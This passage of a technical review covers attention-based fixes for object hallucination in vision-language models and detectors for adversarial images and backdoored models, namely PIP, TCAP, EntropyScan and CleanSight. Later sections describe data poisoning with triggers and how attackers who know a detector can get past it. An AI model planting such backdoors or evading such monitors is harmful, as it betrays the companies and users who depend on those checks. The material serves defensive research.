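On POPE, VisFlow raised LLaVA-1.5's average F1 from 77.2 to 87.0. Huang and colleagues measured 82.2 for the same model with greedy decoding, and the gain would be about half as large against that baseline. VisFlow's baseline may be lower because the prompt told the model to find evidence before answering.

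Tang and colleagues included a control with random heads. Switching off the four heads most focused on the image raised the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 20% to 46%, while switching off four random heads left it at 20%. This confirms that the model needs its image heads, but it doesn't show what strengthening them would do.

*What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) compares steering sets of 100 heads, chosen by scores meant to find visual heads, with steering 20 random sets from the same layers, in each of 12 settings. The chosen heads placed three to six times as much attention on the image as the random ones, but steering them worked no better. Among the random sets, attention to the image also didn't predict how well steering worked. Gains attributed to "visual heads" therefore need to be compared with the effect of making the same change to other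 heads in the same layers.

### Copying one head's map to a whole layer

*Shallow Focus, Deep Fixes* (Zhang, Quan and colleagues, 2025) reports that attention sinks among image tokens are dense in the first two layers and sparse in deeper ones, and that hallucinated words are associated with fewer "dense" heads in the early layers.

They count an image token as a sink if its average attention score is above about 0.0015 or 0.002, and a head as dense if at least 15% of its image tokens are sinks. Spreading a head's attention evenly over LLaVA's 576 image tokens would give each one 0.0017, so these sinks are not the rare tokens described earlier, and a dense head is one that attends broadly to the image. They found that broad early attention goes with fewer hallucinations, but position in the caption could again explain part of this, because the comparison pools words from all positions.

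EVAS takes the head with the most such tokens in layer 2 and copies its attention map to all 32 heads of that layer. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, this reduced the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 51.0% to 36.4%. The same change in layer 3 reduced it to 46.8% at best, so the choice of layer matters. Copying a randomly chosen head's map would have been a useful further control, to test whether broad attention helps or making all heads alike is enough.

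EVAS lowered hallucination in all nine models tested, but by very different amounts. Hallucination fell from 45.8% to 32.4% in InternVL, but only from 25.0% to 23.1% in Qwen2-VL, which started lower.

### Removing suspect image tokens

In *Hallucinatory Image Tokens* (2025), Che, Liu and colleagues trace hallucinated objects to particular image tokens. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 described apples and oranges on a fruit stand that had neither. When they replaced three image tokens with zeros, the caption no longer mentioned either fruit and instead mentioned the kiwis that were there.

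Their method, EAZY, works in three passes:

1. The model describes the image. For each object word, EAZY finds the few image tokens with the most attention (five for LLaVA-1.5).
2. It replaces all these tokens with zeros and has the model describe the image again. Objects that disappear count as hallucinated.
3. It restores the other tokens, keeps the zeros only for the hallucinated objects, and generates the final caption.

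The tokens responsible for hallucinated objects make up about 1.5% of the image. On 200 images that reliably caused hallucinations, removing the top five tokens for each hallucinated object eliminated 74% of those objects. Removing the top eight eliminated about 80% of hallucinated objects and about 10% of real ones.

This difference is useful for detection, but object size partly explains it. A large real object covers many tokens, so losing eight of them leaves plenty of evidence. The real objects that disappeared tended to be small or near the edge of the picture.

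Che and colleagues also tried other replacements for the same tokens. Using the average image token removed 67% of the hallucinated objects, a random one 63% and a neighbouring one 61%, so most of the effect comes from disturbing these positions, whatever the replacement. These tests don't show how many hallucinated objects would disappear if the researchers zeroed the same number of tokens elsewhere.

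*MINT* (Wang, Yang and Zhou, 2025) removes tokens for a different reason. The researchers found that generated tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B attend mostly to the image in the first layer, the question in the second, and the system prompt from the third on. They infer that the model has largely understood both image and question after two layers, so MINT ranks image tokens by their attention in layer 2 and hides the lowest quarter from later layers. It then uses contrastive decoding, which compares the model's prediction with one made without the image and favours words that the image makes more likely.

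MINT's own results contradict the claim that the model has finished with the image after the first two layers. Hiding all but an eighth of the image tokens after those layers lowered POPE accuracy from 82.1% to 70.2%. Knockout and removal experiments also show that the model uses the image well beyond layer 2.

Hiding the lowest quarter contributed little to MINT's gains:

| Image tokens kept | Contrastive decoding | POPE accuracy | MME score |
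|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | No | 82.1% | 1,917 |
| 75% | No | 82.4% | 1,880 |
| 75% | Yes | 85.7% | 1,987 |
| 50% | No | 80.0% | 1,875 |
| 50% | Yes | 83.9% | 2,009 |

The table lacks a row with contrastive decoding and all the image tokens, so hiding tokens may add nothing to the full method.

### Gains that come from decoding

Contrastive decoding itself may not work for the reason its users give. Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, attribute the method's gains on POPE to two side effects. One is a crude shift of the answers in a single direction. The other comes from a rule, usually used with the method, that excludes words much less likely than the top one. If the top word has a probability of 0.6 and the threshold is a tenth of that, the model can't choose any word below 0.06. The rule makes random sampling behave more like greedy decoding, which already hallucinates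 less.

*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested three contrastive methods, extending the criticism to captions and examining the models' internals. In the method that adds noise to the image, the correction separated hallucinated from correct "yes" answers with an AUROC of 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. In captions, the corrections raised the probability of hallucinated objects as often as they lowered it. Replacing the corrections with random noise of similar size left the scores unchanged or improved them.

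Neither study tests MINT, but MINT uses random sampling with the same exclusion rule, so the same problem probably explains some of its gain. It doesn't explain PAI's results, because PAI also reduced hallucinations under greedy decoding. *Beyond Attention Imbalance* (2026) avoids the problem by using greedy decoding for all its tests.

### Fewer errors or fewer objects

A caption that mentions fewer objects has fewer chances to be wrong. If each object has a 10% chance of being hallucinated, a caption with six objects contains a hallucination 47% of the time, and one with three objects does 27% of the time. In Huang and colleagues' results, limiting LLaVA-1.5's captions to 64 tokens, with no other change, lowered the share with a hallucinated object from 45.0% to 20.6%.

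A fair test must therefore also measure recall, the share of objects in the image that the caption mentions. The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5 before and after each intervention, with F1 for PAI.

| Method | Captions with a hallucinated object (%) | Mentioned objects that are hallucinated (%) | Recall or F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAI (Liu and colleagues) | 46.2 → 24.6 | 13.8 → 6.8 | F1 75.9 → 74.7 |
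| VisFlow (Tang and colleagues), up to 64 tokens | 20.0 → 15.0 | 6.8 → 3.8 | Recall 59.1 → 63.1 |
| EVAS (Zhang and colleagues) | 51.0 → 36.4 | 15.2 → 9.9 | Recall 75.2 → 75.2 |
| EAZY (Che and colleagues) | 49.6 → 38.8 | 14.4 → 11.4 | – |
| MINT (Wang and colleagues), up to 64 tokens | 25.0 → 18.0 | 7.9 → 4.7 | Recall 54.9 → 60.1 |
| MINT, up to 512 tokens | 64.0 → 61.0 | 16.1 → 14.2 | Recall 70.9 → 77.1 |

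The reductions in hallucinations from VisFlow, EVAS and MINT didn't come from leaving out real objects. EVAS shortened captions only slightly, from an average length of 102.2 to 97.7. MINT's figures are less certain because they come from 100 images, where a drop from 25% to 18% is a difference of seven captions.

Other results show a loss of detail. In MINT's comparison, PAI lowered recall from 70.9% to 67.3% in long captions, although it used a different decoding method from the baseline. *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models through Aligning Attention Distribution* (2025) describes a "Focused" setting that reduced hallucinations but missed a knife and fork that were in the image, while a more balanced setting kept more detail.

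Effects on other tasks are mostly small. EAZY lowered LLaVA-1.5's MME score from 1,511 to 1,496, and PAI didn't noticeably help with questions about comparisons and relations. MINT reduced MiniGPT-4's overall performance on MME.

### Newer methods

Several methods try to avoid a fixed boost. *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (2026) monitors the average logit of the image tokens and intervenes only when it drops below a threshold, with a correction that grows with the shortfall. *CAST* (2026) uses the finding that caption requests raise LLaVA-1.5-7B's attention to the image, and steers attention heads accordingly. *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations* (2026) adjusts attention head by head.

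*MHSA* (2026) gives examples of corrections in both directions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer about whether a person was present changed from an incorrect "no" to a correct "yes", and InternVL2-8B stopped reporting a cup that didn't exist. A general shift towards "no" couldn't produce both corrections, but selected examples can't show how often each kind happens.

LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023 and hallucinates more than many later models, so gains on it may not carry over to them. On Qwen3-VL-8B, moving attention off the visual sinks didn't help, but doubling attention to a swapped image helped.

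### What an improvement says about the cause

*System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) criticises studies that treat any drop in hallucinations as proof that the model had attended too little to the image. Raising the image's share of attention necessarily lowers the share of everything else. In the PAI example, the text's share fell from 70% to 48%, and that fall could be what reduces hallucinations.

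VisFlow lowered the share of captions containing a hallucinated object from 20% to 15% by combining changes to image tokens with cuts to text and system-prompt attention. Either set of changes alone lowered it to 16%. A researcher who had tested only one could have blamed neglect of the image or too much reliance on text, depending on which they tested.

Too much attention to the image may also cause errors. *Modality Bias in LVLMs* (2025) reports hallucinations in which the model relies too heavily on the image and others in which it relies too heavily on text. Its method is intended to balance the two.

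Some methods change what tokens pass on instead of how much attention they get. *Focus Matters* replaces the values of image tokens that receive little attention. On MMHal-Bench, which also tests attributes and relations, this reduced hallucinations in Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2.5 but not in LLaVA-1.5-13B. *BOS Summary* (2026) keeps the text sink's role but writes a summary of the image into it, so the attention it already draws delivers visual information. Improving the content of tokens can therefore help a model even when the right tokens already get enough attention.

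## Attention and tampering: altered images and backdoored models

In the experiments described so far, the models made mistakes without any tampering. An attacker can also cause mistakes by tampering with an image or with the model. In an altered image, which researchers call an adversarial example, the attacker has changed the pixels, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that an intact model answers wrongly or violates its safety rules. To create a backdoor, the attacker tampers with the data used to fine-tune a model. The model then behaves normally unless an input contains the attacker's trigger, such as a small patch in a photograph. Backdoors are a risk for companies that fine-tune models on customers' data and for anyone who downloads a fine-tuned model from a stranger.

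A defender who has the weights can record attention scores for both altered images and backdoored models, but can rarely compare scores with and without the alteration or trigger. The original image is usually unavailable, and the backdoor's trigger is unknown. Detectors therefore measure attention on ordinary inputs and check for departures from it.

### An irrelevant question about the image

Zhang, Xie and colleagues ask the model about something that has nothing to do with the user's request. Their method, which Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *PIP*, introduced as the first of its kind for vision-language models, works in three steps:

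1. Ask the model a yes-or-no question about the image, such as "Is there a clock?", and record the attention from the first word of its answer to each image token. InstructBLIP-7B has 32 layers and 32 image tokens. PIP keeps only the highest score among the heads, which leaves 1,024 numbers.
2. Do this for 5,000 clean photographs and an altered copy of each, and train a linear classifier to separate the two groups.
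3. Ask the same question about every new image and let the classifier decide. Whether the model's answer is right doesn't matter.

In a test where half of the images were altered in the same way as the training images, PIP caught 96.5% of the altered images (recall), and 99.0% of the images it flagged were in fact altered (precision). A harder test used 200 images from an outside attack that had worked on commercial chatbots, along with the 200 originals. Recall was at least 98% and precision was over 90% for all four versions of InstructBLIP. A decision tree that used only two of the 1,024 numbers still caught 90% of the altered images in the first test, with 86% precision.

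The choice of model may have made the task easier. InstructBLIP condenses each image into 32 tokens that don't correspond to fixed patches, so the 27th token probably plays a similar role for every picture. In a model like LLaVA, each image token's content depends on what its patch of the photograph shows, so normal attention would vary more from picture to picture.

High precision in a balanced test can also hide a false-alarm problem. In a test with a kind of alteration the classifier hadn't been trained on, PIP raised false alarms on 10% of clean images. With ten clean images for every altered one, half of its alarms were false. If one image in a thousand were altered, about 99% of its alarms would be false. Asking three questions and requiring two alarms raised precision in the ten-to-one test from 50% to 89% without lowering recall. Recall fell for fainter alterations, to 83% when they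 were half as strong as those in training and to 38% when they were a quarter as strong.

PIP needs a separate classifier for each model, and Zhang and colleagues tested it only on the BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP families. They didn't test an attacker who knew about the extra question. The main attention-based backdoor studies of 2026 leave PIP out of their comparisons, so they don't show how well it works on newer models. Some altered images from 2026 succeed while the model's attention to the system prompt collapses. PIP doesn't measure that collapse directly because it records only attention to the image.

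### Filtering the training data

A company that fine-tunes a model on a customer's data can check the data for poisoned samples before releasing the model. An earlier detector, BYE, looked for images on which attention collapses onto a small area. This method suits a trigger confined to a small patch, but not one spread over the whole image. If a patch covers four of 576 image tokens and receives all of the image's attention, the spatial entropy of that attention can't exceed ln 4, or about 1.4. If the trigger covers every token, the entropy can reach ln 576, or about 6.4, the same maximum as for a clean image.

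Liu, Fang and Cong (2026), in *TCAP*, therefore measure how attention is divided among the system prompt, the image and the user's text, regardless of where in the image it goes. They fine-tune the model on the suspect data, run it on every training sample, and record this split in the attention from the first answer token. Poisoned samples changed the split in a few heads in the deeper layers. Some of these heads shifted attention from the system prompt to the part of the input containing the trigger, while others shifted it towards the system prompt.

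TCAP uses only the system prompt's share to find these heads, because the system prompt is the one part of the input that stays the same in every sample. For each head, it fits a mixture of one to five bell curves to the shares of all samples and divides the curves into a large group, presumably clean, and a small one. With $f_{\text{large}}$ and $f_{\text{small}}$ for the two groups' curves and $\epsilon$ for a tiny constant, the head's separation score is

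$$\left(\int \min\!\big(f_{\text{large}}(x),\, f_{\text{small}}(x)\big)\,dx + \epsilon\right)^{-1}$$

An overlap of 0.02 gives a score of about 50, and an overlap of 0.2 gives about 5. TCAP takes the ten heads with the highest scores in the last eight layers and uses each head's output as a vote on whether a sample is poisoned. It then jointly estimates which samples are poisoned and how reliable each head is, giving noisy heads less weight. The company deletes the flagged samples and fine-tunes again.

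The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for finding poisoned samples in the ScienceQA benchmark. BYE's scores are in brackets.

| Trigger | InternVL2.5-8B | LLaVA-NeXT-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 100 (98) | 100 (7) | 96 (25) |
| Picture blended over the image | 98 (0) | 99 (3) | 95 (16) |
| Wave pattern | 92 (10) | 90 (8) | 87 (10) |
| Slight warping | 99 (4) | 82 (8) | 93 (17) |
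| Change in the image's frequencies | 85 (10) | 88 (9) | 83 (17) |

TCAP also found triggers in the text, with F1 scores of 88 to 100. In the two newer models, BYE failed even on patches, so attention doesn't reliably collapse onto a patch in those models.

Missing a few poisoned samples can leave a backdoor working. When the trigger was a blended picture, TCAP missed 7% of the poisoned samples for Qwen3-VL, and the trigger still worked 15.6% of the time after the second round of fine-tuning. In the other two models, it worked at most 0.2% of the time.

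The method is also sensitive to its settings. For the wave pattern in LLaVA-NeXT, F1 was 62 with eight heads, 90 with ten and 80 with twelve. Choosing the heads from all layers instead of the last eight layers lowered F1 to 14. Liu and colleagues chose the settings that did best in these tests. A company that doesn't know which samples are poisoned can't tune the settings, so its results could be worse.

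### What a drop in attention to the system prompt means

Liu and colleagues suggest that heads shift attention away from the system prompt to get around the safety limits it sets. Their experiments don't support this reading well, because the system prompts listed for the five datasets contain no safety limits. They only tell the model how to answer, for example with the letter of the correct option.

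The text sink offers a simpler explanation. TCAP counts role markers and other formatting tokens as part of the system prompt, so it probably counts the sink at the start of the input as well. Heads attend to the sink when no other token is relevant to them. A trigger is relevant to a head that has learned to respond to it, so that head's attention would leave the sink whatever the system prompt contained.

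In *Assimilation Matters*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) saw such a shift in the text encoders of CLIP-type models. The start token received most of the attention in clean texts, but when a text contained a trigger, the trigger received it instead. This shift developed gradually as the model learned the backdoor. Attention to the system prompt can therefore help detect tampering, but it doesn't show whether the model is following the prompt's instructions.

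### Judging a finished model

Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model has no training data to filter. *EntropyScan* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to judge the model as a whole using only clean images. The method compares it with the official model it was fine-tuned from, so it works only when the official model is available.

EntropyScan uses the language model's first layer. For each head, it takes the attention from the latest token to the image, rescales it so that the image tokens' shares $p_j$ sum to 1, and computes a variant of entropy called Tsallis entropy:

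$$H_2 = 1 - \sum_j p_j^2$$

EntropyScan averages the result over heads and generated tokens for each of 200 photographs. It then measures how far each model's values lie from the official model's typical value. It reports a backdoor if the suspect model's distances exceed the official model's with an AUROC of at least 0.8.

This entropy squares each token's share of attention, so it mostly reflects the few most-attended tokens, although Ge and colleagues say they chose it because it is sensitive to the many small scores. In the earlier example with two peaks, each peak holds 30% of the image's attention and the other 574 tokens share 40%. The two peaks together lower $H_2$ by 0.18, while the other tokens together lower it by only 0.0003.

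The choice of layer also limits what the result can mean. In the first layer, a token's query depends only on that token and its position, because no earlier layer has mixed in information from other tokens. The last token of a fixed prompt therefore has the same query for every image. A change in entropy there shows that fine-tuning has altered how image tokens enter the language model or how the model first processes them, not which parts of the input it uses to answer.

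The main test used 96 backdoored models and 96 clean ones, based on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Otter-3B. EntropyScan flagged none of the clean models. It caught every model backdoored with two of the three attacks, and 88% and 94% of those backdoored with two versions of the third. Each clean model had been fine-tuned with the same settings as a backdoored one. This is a strong control because ordinary fine-tuning also changes attention. But it covers only similar kinds of fine-tuning, and other kinds, such as long training on X-rays, might move a clean model further from the official one.

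EntropyScan can miss weak backdoors. When a trigger worked only 16% to 22% of the time, the average score was about 0.77, below the detection threshold. Detection became more reliable as the backdoor became more effective.

### Checking each input as it arrives

CleanSight monitors a model in use. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) began *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* with an experiment on a backdoored LLaVA. Changing the pixels of an image that contained the trigger hardly weakened the backdoor. When they spread the model's attention evenly over the image, the trigger stopped working, although it was still there. Because they changed the attention directly, this is better evidence than a correlation that the backdoor depended on uneven attention to the image.

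They also found that a trigger draws attention from the user's question to the image. CleanSight therefore divides the image's share of attention by the question's share, separately for each head in three middle layers. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, these are layers 10 to 12, which gives 96 ratios. Both shares come from the same softmax, so as long as the text sink lies outside the question, it lowers both by the same factor and doesn't change their ratio.

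From 200 clean examples, the method learns each ratio's mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$. A new input with ratios $r_k$ gets the score

$$d = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{96}\left(\frac{r_k - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}\right)^2}$$

If every ratio is one standard deviation from its mean, $d$ is 9.8. If one of them is seven standard deviations away instead, $d$ rises to 12. A single unusual head can therefore raise $d$ noticeably, while an average over heads could hide it. CleanSight flags inputs that score higher than 99% of the clean examples. It then blocks the image tokens that receive the most attention in all later layers, and the model answers without them.

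Across six attacks and four datasets, triggers worked at least 92% of the time without a defence and at most 4.7% of the time with CleanSight. In Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, CleanSight cut the triggers' success rate from 100% to 0% for all three attacks tested. Scores on clean inputs usually changed little, but for one attack, clean accuracy on a question set fell from 66.5% to 53.3%.

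False alarms do less harm with CleanSight than with PIP. A user whose clean photograph sets off PIP may get no answer, but CleanSight still lets the model answer using most of the information it gathered in the first 12 layers. When Zhang and colleagues applied the blocking step to every input, accuracy on clean questions fell by about 9 to 14 points, so a false alarm usually does no visible harm.

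CleanSight probably hides most of the picture after layer 12, because it blocks any image token that gets an attention score above 0.0001 in at least one head. A head that spreads just 10% of its attention evenly over LLaVA's 576 image tokens gives each one 0.00017. LLaVA can tolerate the loss because much of the visual information has reached the text tokens by that layer. A threshold ten times higher also stopped nearly all triggers, so hiding that much may not be necessary. But the choice of tokens matters, since removing a random 90% of them left the triggers working almost every time.

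### The detectors side by side

Each detector's developers produced these results themselves, using different models and attacks. *Context-Shielded Backdoor Attack against Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, November 2026) rebuilt all three detectors and tested them on the same LLaVA-1.5-7B models. The table gives the AUROC for telling images with a trigger from clean ones. BadNet uses a visible patch, the next three attacks use fainter changes, and the last two were designed for vision-language models. STRIP and ToT analyze the model's responses instead of its attention.

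| Attack | EntropyScan | TCAP | CleanSight | STRIP | ToT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Blended | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| ISSBA | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| WaNet | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| TrojVLM | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| VLOOD | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.61 |

CleanSight was the most consistent of the attention detectors. The split of attention between image and text was a better sign of a trigger than the spread of attention within the image, so triggers seem to change how much the model attends to the image more reliably than how it spreads that attention.

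The comparison isn't equally fair to all three methods. EntropyScan was designed to judge whole models, but here it scores single inputs, using entropy from all 32 layers instead of only the first layer. Its low values here are weak evidence of how well it works for its original purpose. TCAP was designed to search a poisoned dataset without any clean examples. The comparison gives it 1,000 clean images for reference, but averages over heads instead of selecting ten heads. In TCAP's own tests, averaging over heads cut F1 from at least 95 to at most 43. CleanSight's detector is closest to its original form, and the same researcher led both its development and the comparison.

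### Responses and hidden states as alternatives

STRIP blends the input with each of eight clean images and checks whether the answers stay similar, which would suggest that a trigger controls them. ToT scrambles the question and checks whether the answer stays the same. ToT did worse than CleanSight on all six attacks. STRIP did worse than CleanSight on four, equally well on one and slightly better on the sixth, TrojVLM. A second version of STRIP, which is given the words the attacker wants the model to produce, scored at least 0.95 on every attack, but a defender would rarely have that information.

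Methods based on responses need more runs of the model. STRIP needs eight extra answers per input, while CleanSight takes its scores from a run the model has to do anyway. But methods like STRIP can work through an interface that returns only text, so they are an option for closed models.

There is less evidence about hidden states. Ge and colleagues compared EntropyScan with a method that averages the hidden states of the image tokens in the first layer and checks whether the suspect and official models form separate clusters. This method matched EntropyScan on the easiest attack and detected 84% to 94% of the models on the second. It detected at most 9% on the hardest, compared with 88% to 94% for EntropyScan. But it was adapted from a method for image classifiers, and averaging over all image tokens could easily erase a local change. A classifier trained on hidden states might do much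 better, as one did at predicting correct answers on POPE.

The study of CLIP-type text encoders shows that evidence from attention and from hidden states can be closely related. As attention moved to the trigger, the hidden states of all the tokens became alike, with an average cosine similarity of around 0.8. The attention shift can explain this, because if every token places 90% of its attention on the trigger, they all receive mostly the same value vector.

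Wang and colleagues built a detector, AMDET, on that similarity. It searches for a vector that, when inserted into ordinary texts, makes their hidden states more alike, which activates a backdoor if there is one. On 3,600 models, it reached an F1 of 89.9% and took about five minutes per model. EntropyScan takes about four seconds, but on four graphics processors instead of one. AMDET looks for triggers in text, so its accuracy can't be compared with that of detectors for images. The search also found features in OpenAI's official CLIP that behave like backdoors although nobody had planted them. A detector has to filter these out to avoid flagging a clean model.

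### Pruning can weaken a model or protect it

CleanSight discards image tokens for safety, but engineers usually discard them to save computation, which can create new weaknesses. In *Still There, No Longer Seen*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for altered images that make a model answer wrongly only after some image tokens are discarded. They counted only questions that the model answered correctly about the unaltered image, both with all image tokens and with some discarded. Across three benchmarks and four compression methods, 20.4% of the altered images caused this failure. With all tokens present, the alterations caused errors in 6.9% of cases.

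The risk generally grew as more tokens were discarded. With one method, the failure rate on TextVQA was 11% when LLaVA kept 192 of its 576 image tokens and 32% when it kept 32. A safety test of the full model would miss these failures if the deployed version discards tokens.

Such failures depend on which tokens are kept as well as how many are lost. Li and colleagues took a set of these failures and swapped 7.5% of the kept tokens for the same number of discarded ones. A random swap corrected 17% of the answers, and a well-chosen one corrected 42%. They used the correct answers to choose the tokens, so the method helps diagnose the failures but isn't a practical way to fix them.

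Pruning can also change how often a model refuses harmful requests. *Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs* (Gu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on three benchmarks of harmful requests that include images. The table gives the percentage of requests the model refused.

| Pruning | SafeBench | HADES | MM-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 8.5 | 33.7 |
| FastV | 0.0 | 29.8 | 38.2 |
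| Their method | 31.5 | 30.0 | 39.5 |

Pruning with FastV eliminated refusals on SafeBench but increased them on the other two benchmarks, so testing on only one benchmark could have made it look either dangerous or protective.

Gu and colleagues describe their method as removing image tokens that fit poorly with the language model's text. They measure fit by the highest attention each image token receives from any token in the second half of the text tokens, and they discard the image tokens with the lowest values. FastV also discards the least-attended tokens, but it ranks them by average attention in an early layer, while Gu and colleagues' method works in the middle layers.

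The gains are less certain than they appear in the table, because Gu and colleagues chose the best layer for each benchmark using part of that benchmark's data. Using layer 14 for every benchmark still raised refusals to 30.5% on SafeBench, but only to 35.6% on MM-SafetyBench. Pruning also lowered accuracy in reading text, from 861 to 753 on OCRBench. An existing defence that adds safety instructions to the prompt raised refusals on SafeBench to 72.0%, far more than pruning did, and combining the two raised them to 93.8%. Pruning therefore looks more useful as an addition to other defences than as a replacement for them.

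Their method also helped a little against altered images. The model already refused at least 90% of the harmful requests in that test, and pruning raised this to 97–99%. But the attacker had prepared the images for an older Qwen model and hadn't taken the pruning into account.

### Attackers who know the detector

Once a detector is published, attackers can learn what they need to hide from it. CleanSight and EntropyScan each include a test against an attacker who knows how the detector works, but PIP and TCAP do not. In both tests, the attacker controlled the model's training.

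CleanSight's developers tried three strategies for evading its detection or its pruning, each with three kinds of trigger. It still detected 92% to 100% of the inputs with a trigger, and triggers worked at most 7.4% of the time after pruning. Zhang and colleagues argue that a backdoor has to redirect attention to the trigger, so an attacker can't fully hide that shift without breaking the backdoor.

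EntropyScan's result is weaker than its developers suggest. As the attacker put more effort into hiding the backdoor, the detector's average score fell from 0.91 to 0.81, just above the threshold of 0.8, and some individual models may well have fallen below it. The trigger still worked 70% of the time, down from 81%. Ge and colleagues see a conflict between hiding a backdoor and keeping it effective, and their numbers show one. But the attacker gave up little effectiveness to get close to the threshold, and they didn't test stronger attempts at hiding.

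The November comparison also included an attack designed around the detectors' assumptions. It lowered the scores of EntropyScan to 0.55, CleanSight to 0.58, TCAP to 0.67 and both response-based methods to about 0.5. CleanSight's success against its developers' own three strategies therefore didn't extend to one they hadn't considered.

Earlier work on text classifiers gives a reason to expect this. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained models that made nearly the same predictions as the originals but had different attention weights. If this holds for backdoored models, a backdoor need not produce any particular attention pattern, and an attacker who controls the training can look for one that the detector doesn't flag. Attackers who can only alter an image have less freedom because they can't change the model's weights, but they can still try many alterations against a known detector and keep one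 that passes.
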